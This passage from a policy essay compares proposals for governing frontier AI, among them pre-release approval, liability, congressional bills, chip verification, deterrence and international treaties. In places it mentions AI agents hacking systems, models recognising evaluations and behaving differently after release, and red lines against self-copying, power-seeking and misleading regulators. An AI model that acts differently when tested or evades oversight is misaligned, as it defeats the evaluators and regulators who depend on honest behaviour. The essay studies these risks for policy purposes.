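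| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Auditor hired by the company; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register; audits stay voluntary | State Government Operations Agency | Auditor loses registration |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

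### Approval before release

All these laws let a company release a model without getting approval first. But Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives medicines. At the same hearing, Altman suggested an agency that would license the most capable models. Before a model's release, Hinton also demands statistical evidence that it does more good than harm.

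The case for approval is that some harms can't be undone. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer hadn't shown it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries where it was on sale. Kelsey would have acted too late if she had needed proof of harm first.

But a medicine has a stated use and dose, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who don't, whereas a frontier model has millions of uses, and many of its possible harms would affect people who never used it. Unlike medicines, frontier models can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so an agency might approve a model based on behaviour that stops after release.

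Regulatory capture is also a danger, since industry fees pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget. Delay can hurt people too, who may wait years for a product that would have helped them. Officials hear much more about the bad products they approved than about the good ones they delayed.

China comes closest to trying this with AI. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. They have still released many models, so requiring approval doesn't have to bring an industry to a halt. But the assessment covers political content as well as safety, which shows that a government can also use the power to refuse approval to control political content.

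### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens but lets the company decide how to be careful. This is attractive because no official needs to understand the model in advance, and the company, which knows the most about the model, has a financial reason to look for problems.

Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster would cost *H*, has probability *p*, and the company can pay at most *W*, the company's expected bill is *p* × min(*H*, *W*). Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company has $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $1 billion. The company would save money by refusing a $2 billion safety measure that removed the risk entirely, even though everyone else would be far better off with it. Anthropic's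 stock-market value of about $2 trillion doesn't solve this, because a company that had just caused such a disaster would no longer be worth that much.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts address this problem by awarding extra damages in smaller cases where the same carelessness could have caused a catastrophe, so that a company pays for the larger risk while it still can. Weil would also require insurance. Insurers have their own reasons to inspect clients and charge careless ones more, but they normally set prices from past claims, and there are no past AI catastrophes. The American nuclear industry had the same problem. Congress made reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Together these now provide about $16 billion, and Congress limited what the operators owe beyond that.

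Existing liability law doesn't fit agents very well. The main American law against hacking covers people who break in intentionally, and a developer can truthfully say it never meant its agents to attack anyone. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would close this gap by making developers liable when their AI does something that would be unlawful for a person, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains. The EU is extending liability too. Its revised rules on defective products, which member countries must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove the developer was careless.

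Either approach depends on the victim knowing what happened. Some victims of the 2026 break-ins noticed nothing, and job applicants seldom learn that software rejected them. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to report.

### Preparing for failures

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments put too much faith in controlling who can build powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that training keeps getting cheaper, so a policy that relies on keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them will eventually fail, and may fail suddenly. They also argue that licensing concentrates AI in a few companies, where one mistake can affect everybody.

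They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favour measures that are worth having however AI turns out, such as more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They also want companies to report incidents, as the supporters of SB 53 do, but they don't want officials deciding who may train or release a model.

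The Hugging Face attack gives this programme some support, because the company needed a Chinese open-weight model to finish its investigation. A licensing regime that kept such models off the market would have left the company with fewer options.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) offers a more detailed plan for a similar problem, without sharing all of Narayanan and Kapoor's views. A public authority would keep a register of possible emergencies. For each emergency, AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file what they would do and at what point. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. A plan of this kind would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face couldn't tell who had attacked it.

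Mengesha also explains why companies won't prepare enough for failures on their own. Each would pay the full cost of its preparations while everyone else shared the benefit. Resilience therefore requires government action, through either public money or legal duties. It can't help with a failure from which nobody recovers, so someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument will think it prepares for the wrong kind of disaster. People who expect failures to start small will see it as the obvious place to spend money.

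### Rules for harms that are already happening

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, wants governments to begin with the products people already encounter. In *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), it and two other advocacy groups asked regulators to enforce existing laws vigorously and lawmakers to set simple prohibitions, such as a ban on software that claims to read emotions. For other uses, companies would have to show that their systems weren't harmful.

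Simple prohibitions suit regulators with few staff. An inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a company sells emotion-reading software, but deciding whether its bias assessment was good enough could take months. AI Now has been sceptical of audits partly because they can lend respectability to a product that shouldn't exist. But a ban also stops any good uses. An employer that gives up hiring software goes back to relying on managers, who can be biased too.

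Colorado passed a more flexible law, SB 24-205, which would have required risk assessments to prevent discrimination in hiring, housing and lending. The legislature later repealed and replaced it, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes. The replacement and new California rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

State attorneys general can already use consumer law against fraud, deception and some unfair pricing, without relying on anyone's forecast. Nathan Johnson, the attorney general-elect of Texas, has promised a 30-day review of the state's laws for gaps, saying that "predatory practices are predatory, no matter what's driving them". Consumer law would do very little about loss of control, but AI Now doesn't claim otherwise.

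### Private regulators, and rules for companies

Dean Ball thinks a government agency would be too slow and too short of expertise to write good technical rules. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that government license private bodies to set standards and inspect developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that earned a certificate would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a private body became careless, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

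Competition between the private bodies might produce better rules than a single agency would, but it might also produce more lenient ones, since developers choose their regulator. Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, gave high ratings to mortgage securities that failed in 2008. Ball's answer is the threat of revocation, but a government would have to be willing to strip protection from several of the country's largest companies at once, and have the expertise to know when to do it. California's SB 813 is a cautious version of the idea, with much weaker protection in court.

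Ball has also argued, with the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, that the heaviest rules should apply to companies rather than models. The rules might cover any company that spends a great deal on AI research each year. Regulators would look at how the company manages risk across all its work, including models it never sells and improvements that need little training compute. This approach fits the events of 2026 rather well, because several of the incidents came from failures of testing and supervision unrelated to a model's size. But a small company with a clever method could build something dangerous without being covered. Rules for companies and rules for models can be combined, and SB 53 already uses both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold.

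### The case against binding rules

The Trump administration argues that binding rules would slow American companies and help China overtake them. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as background to New York's law.

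Andreessen argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, so more people will die if it is slowed down. He compares the movement for AI regulation to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He thinks today's bootleggers are AI executives who want rules that keep out competitors. His firm could lose a lot from regulation, but economists with no such stake also worry about who benefits from it.

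There is good evidence that technology regulation can be expensive. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of apps out of the Google Play store and halved the number of new ones. But that law applied to almost every developer, including people working alone. The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Most of these companies already published something similar to what SB 53 requires, and it lets them use their existing reports. Requiring approval before release would cost companies much more, so the evidence from the EU should weigh more heavily against that proposal.

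The strength of the argument that regulation would help China take the lead in AI also depends on the rule. A duty to report break-ins would hardly decide which country leads, but a long compulsory wait between models could, unless China accepted one too.

Another objection is that lawmakers regulate before they know enough. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, partly because it set strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for how people used the model. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his demand for "empirical evidence and science" and accuses him of ignoring it in a later executive order. The demand is reasonable, but some of the evidence exists only inside the companies. That is a reason to pass disclosure laws first, even if you doubt that stricter rules will ever be necessary.

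Businesses disagree about all of these proposals. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the most dangerous deployments.

### Washington in December 2026

The United States has no compulsory national rules for frontier models. Under a voluntary arrangement, companies can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models. Axios reports that in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and that Mythos later returned in limited form with added safeguards. The administration opposes binding rules, but it has already done what a licensing agency would do, without the clear standards that Ball said were missing. Companies have more reason to fear capricious decisions now than they would under a decent law.

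The federal testing centre is also poorly prepared to take on more work. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether leadership and staff changes have damaged the centre's capacity and independence.

In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take control of Congress in January and plan many AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) goes through the proposals. The table leaves out those that would ban superintelligence, such as the Sanders–Casar bill.

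| Proposal | Main supporter | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports, audits and safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary halt a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut down their systems; let the Homeland Security Secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
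| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims sue over hacking by AI agents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Have NIST, the standards institute, set security standards for agents |
| Senate framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Enforceable NIST standards, independent audits before release, incident reports |

The halting power in the FRONTIER Act applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. By then an official may have very little time to act, and the company will probably dispute that the catastrophe is imminent. The power does at least cover development and internal use.

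The main dispute over a federal law is whether it should override state laws. In June, a bipartisan group in the House proposed overriding them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to leave state laws alone. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes.

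Democrats may need some Republican support to pass a bill, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and they are four short. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every Democrat voted in favour. The Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. Supporters could avoid a separate vote by attaching AI provisions to a budget or defence bill that Congress has to pass.

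Congress can investigate without 60 votes or the president's signature. From January the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, and their House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than any in the state laws, except those for incidents that put lives in immediate danger. For now, companies can legally ignore the request.

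## Judging proposals for agreement between states

Even if Congress enacted everything Amodei asks for, the law wouldn't bind a developer in Beijing. Other countries would also have to rely on American officials to protect them from American companies. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia had very little say over how the company trained or tested its models.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, compared this to aviation on a panel with Bengio in February, transcribed in dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Singapore builds no airliners, but millions of people pass through its airport, so it has to care how Boeing and Airbus build theirs. Most countries likewise build no frontier models but have to care how others build them.

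A country can do some things without a treaty. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, for example, wants every government to shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion from a market as large as the EU's might change a company's behaviour, but a small country would mostly deprive its own residents. No country can use market access to stop a model that attacks from abroad and has no customers.

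The case for international agreement is strongest for misuse and loss of control, because a pathogen or a runaway agent could cross borders. Another reason for agreement is that a government may refuse to slow its own companies for fear of falling behind other countries. Many harms don't call for international agreement. For example, a national court can deal with a biased hiring tool, because the harm occurs where an employer uses it.

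### Why each country waits for the other

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to slow AI development or race. In this invented example, each scores 3 if both slow and 1 if both race, and a country that slows alone scores 0. The outcome depends on the score for racing alone.

If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to slow down is unlikely to hold without a penalty for breaking it. But if racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of what it built, each country would rather slow down as long as the other does too. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Slowing down is therefore better when *q* is above one half.

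An agreement could therefore come from evidence that the winner might lose control, which lowers the value of racing alone, or from good verification, which raises *q*. Most of the proposals below try to provide one or the other.

### Shared science

Governments asked for Bengio's International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. It recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments with different aims to accept the same evidence, but it also gives ministers no list of options. At the February panel, Bengio suggested adding a list that describes the likely consequences of each option without recommending any.

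The UN has its own scientific panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. As Aguirre notes, the panel warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling".

Both projects resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which published its first assessment in 1990, 25 years before the Paris Agreement. Shared evidence may do even less to help states agree on AI, since Koçak and her colleagues found that the podcast guests they studied disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. A scientific panel can't settle what agents will do in 2029, even though it can establish what OpenAI's agents did in July.

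### Red lines

A red line is a limit that everyone agrees no AI system or developer may cross. The best-known attempt to draw some with Chinese participation came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Bengio, Russell and Yao proposed five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
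- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

It's impressive that scientists from rival countries agreed on anything this specific, but the lines are hard to apply. The Hugging Face attack crossed the fourth line only if the damage it caused was "serious". The first allows self-improvement with human approval, so Anthropic can use Claude to speed up its research as much as it likes, as long as its staff approve the work. Several lines concern what a system can do, which evaluators can't reliably establish once models recognise tests. A ban on nuclear explosions is much easier to police because seismometers can detect them.

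In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments are nowhere close to agreeing. The nearest they came was a declaration in September 2026, led by Finland and Norway, in which 22 countries said AI must stay under human control. Almost nobody opposes that principle, and it doesn't specify what companies must stop doing.

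### A nuclear inspectorate and a physics laboratory

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They keep accounts of the material and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

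Comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful because both depend on equipment that few suppliers can make. But nobody knows the AI equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. The thresholds in current laws, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, are guesses about which models deserve attention. And unlike plutonium, stolen model weights can be copied any number of times.

The political differences between nuclear and AI inspections may be a bigger problem. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections doesn't oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept them, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The IAEA refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where both countries can veto any response. Inspectors can also miss things. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites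 while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb. They discovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Hassabis wants an inspectorate and an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. European governments founded CERN because none could afford its large accelerators alone, but the leading AI companies can afford their own computers and don't want partners. CERN spends very roughly $1.5 billion a year, while Anthropic's reported computing commitments average over $50 billion a year.

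CERN also publishes its results and stays out of military research. A joint AI laboratory that published its best models would give them to everyone, including people planning attacks. If it kept them secret, it would be very different from CERN.

A joint laboratory would end the race only if nobody else could build frontier models, which would mean banning everyone else from building them and checking that they had stopped. It would also put enormous power in one institution. A laboratory that only did safety research would avoid most of these problems and could be worth having, but it wouldn't slow anyone down.

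### How inspectors could check an agreement

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND paper, that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI by combining six fairly independent methods. Some use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people. They add that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

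Inspectors would probably begin by counting advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, so inspectors could use factory records to trace each chip to its buyer. Chinese factories would have to keep the same records. The count would need to be very accurate. If a country had 10 million chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing.

The table shows what someone could do with hidden chips. The figures are for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, assuming each one performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Newer chips are faster, so someone cheating would need fewer of them.

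| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month | 9½ months |

Next, inspectors would compare the count with the data centres they can find. Satellites can spot large buildings, cooling equipment and new power lines. A site that draws 140 megawatts is hard to disguise, but a 14-megawatt site looks like any other medium-sized data centre. A country could also spread a training run across several sites, though slower connections between sites would make the training less efficient.

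Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is training. The developer keeps a full account of the training run, and an inspector reruns randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether the fingerprints match. If the developer falsified 1% of the pieces, rerunning 300 random pieces would miss every falsified one only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

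This works best for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and the chip activity this produces looks a lot like serving customers. Amodei's proposed speed limit would be even harder to check, because an inspector would have to tell whether engineers had used a new model to help build the next one. Developers also won't let a foreign inspector copy their weights, so the checks would need to run on equipment that both sides trust.

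Insiders can reveal violations that monitoring equipment misses. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make these weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Insiders are likely to be more willing to report violations in some countries than in others. An American engineer who reports a secret training run might lose a job, while a Chinese engineer could go to prison, so each government would have reason to doubt that the other's cheating would come out.

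Even with all these methods, small projects could stay hidden, and they keep getting more capable. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, 10,000 hidden chips could do in about a year what would now take them eight. Verification could therefore give a few years' confidence that nobody is secretly far ahead, but the limits would have to keep falling. That would bring ever more ordinary computing under inspection, which is a serious objection for anyone worried about concentrated power.

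### The dispute over chip exports

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Amodei has long defended the controls, arguing that if Chinese companies have less computing power, the American lead grows, and American companies can give up some of that lead to work on safety without losing first place.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued that the export controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei and speed up the development of Chinese chips. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he could still be right. Washington has been inconsistent. In 2025 it blocked one Nvidia chip made for China, then allowed it in return for a share of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to sales of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now says that the United States will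 restrict advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how hard it is to count chips without the other side's help. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for the last row of the table.

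Some American legislators want chips to report their location. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspicions that its chips contained tracking features or back doors, which the company denied. China is unlikely to accept monitoring that only the United States controls, so chips used to verify an agreement would need a design that both governments can examine.

Much of this dispute depends on whether China would keep an agreement. Anyone who expects China to break it has good reason to want strict controls. If China might comply, there is reason to see the controls partly as something to trade for inspections. There is also reason to worry that every year of restrictions leaves more of China's computing power on chips no foreigner has counted.

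### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying on deterrence rather than trust. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The rival could expect spying first, then covert sabotage of its training runs, then open cyberattacks, and finally perhaps missiles aimed at its data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to strengthen America's chip industry.

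"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM partly as a description of how states already behave. That description has some support, since the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used a computer worm to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Iran replaced the machines and later installed far more.

Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in 2025 that states can't agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, can't easily see one coming, and might only delay it by attacking. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, worried that MAIM would encourage preventive attacks and make a crisis less stable. MAIM requires a country to attack first, based on intelligence about a computer program, whereas nuclear doctrine has it retaliate after an unmistakable attack.

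Suppose 5% of a rival's large training runs are real bids for dominance, and a state's spies correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless runs. Of every 1,000 runs, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. If the state attacked every flagged run, about two thirds of its attacks would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, and real intelligence might be less accurate. Even METR, which had permission to look inside Anthropic, couldn't say confidently what might slow the company's progress.

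Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that deterrence never required perfect information or perfectly clear lines. That's true, and fear of sabotage might make a government more cautious. But it would also give the government a reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make an inspection agreement harder to reach.

### What international lawyers can work with

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the company leaders' warnings show an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

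Lawyers could build on existing international law. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others. Australia could try a similar argument about the Medicare breach, but would probably fail. OpenAI is a private company, and nobody has shown that the American government knew what the agent was doing. The United States also withdrew in 1986 from the arrangement that let other countries routinely take it to the court.

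A treaty could fill part of this gap without limiting AI development. It could set out the steps a careful government must take, such as requiring its companies to report incidents and promptly telling foreign victims about them. A government that did neither would then be breaking a clear rule, even if nobody could force it into court.

### Washington and Beijing

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House also described a continuing dialogue and said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though China's statement referred to an AI dialogue.

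An incident channel could be valuable if agents from one country broke into the other's systems, because a quick explanation might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to admit both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. The channel therefore depends on national reporting laws, which the Trump administration resists. It also depends on the other government answering. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

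The two presidents met again at a summit of Asia-Pacific governments in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff quotes the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

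The two governments' accounts of their hour-long conversation don't match closely enough to show what either side promised. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the American account is right, the new commitment would extend that principle to many more decisions, but it wouldn't affect how companies train their models.

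The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit on the same day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese government talks much more about international rules. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. This year Xi offered developing countries help with AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

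Many governments will find China's proposal for better access to AI more attractive than a treaty written for two rich competitors. It addresses concentration of power, which Western safety proposals often neglect, although it would also increase China's influence. But inspectors couldn't keep track of who was running open-weight models. Better access is also a different goal from verified limits on the most capable systems. China has not offered to let foreigners inspect its own data centres.

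Trump and Xi expect to meet again at this month's G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, thinks agricultural trade is a much easier subject for them than AI or chips.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration organised by President Emmanuel Macron. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and all the signatories.

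The United States and China didn't sign. Neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Bessent took part in the talks, while the EU had no official representative there, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

The most concrete promise is that developers will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover a model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, although somebody has to notice a problem before a shutdown can help. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

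Much of the rest of the declaration leaves signatories room to do nothing. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reports, the signatories recognise the value of sharing information and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the 2025 call for red lines, says the declaration lacks teeth.

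CeSIA is right about enforcement. A standard format for test results could still help governments compare models and later write the format into law. The declaration will have achieved something if its signatories have published comparable results a year from now.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI benefits the public.

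Burnham announced this on 30 November, after AISI had warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI was "highly uncertain" about this, but said there was "no reliable evidence" that present methods would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

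The summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year away. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, agents will by then be able to complete tasks eight times as long as they can now. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until the summit, and AISI has promised to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes the partnership under which AISI is also working more closely with Canada's safety institute on evaluations and standards.

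Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to join. However, in September a White House official said the United States would press G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that the G20 can't compel anyone but that governments often cite its language when they act at home. Since the G20 works by consensus, the easiest compact to sign would be one that repeats the four principles and leaves out how anyone would check compliance.

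Britain has expertise to offer through AISI. America's federal testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A government that can't test frontier models itself might welcome AISI's help whether or not it signs an agreement.

Britain has chosen to seek an agreement with other states before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare companies conflicting rules. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require the company to report incidents and admit independent experts without American or Chinese consent.

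## Judging proposals to halt or ban superintelligence

A company could keep every promise in the Paris declaration and still try to build superintelligence. The people in this section want to prevent that. They disagree about how long a halt should last and whether it should apply to the research, the training or the finished system.

### Pauses, conditional prohibitions and bans

A temporary pause ends on a set date or when a particular task is done. In 1974, for example, a group of biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions, and most of the work went ahead. A conditional prohibition has no end date and lasts until some condition is met, which may never happen. A permanent ban has no provision for ending it, although a legislature can always repeal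 its own law.

A reader can learn more about a proposed halt from the procedure for ending it than from whether it is called a "pause" or a "ban". In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. The halt is still in force because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019. Anyone who proposes a "pause" on AI should be able to say who can end it and what happens if a country withdraws.

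### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. The signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did people who agree about little else, such as Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 134,015 signatures by autumn 2026.

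Unlike the pause letter, the statement doesn't imply that six months would be enough. But both its conditions are hard to apply. Bommasani found no established process for working out what AI experts agree on, so nobody is responsible for announcing a consensus. Public buy-in could be shown by a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the statement doesn't say in which countries.

It also assigns no tasks to governments or companies and sets no penalties, which made it easy to sign, even for someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away and would lose nothing from a ban. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the two conditions and adds more specific demands, including an off-switch and a ban on systems that copy themselves or resist being turned off, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

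### A draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt under a treaty, and in November 2025 four researchers at their institute, MIRI, drafted one. Aaron Scher and his colleagues called it *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its main terms are:

- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Inspectors monitor runs above 10²² FLOP.
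- **Chips.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must register them and keep them where inspectors can monitor them.
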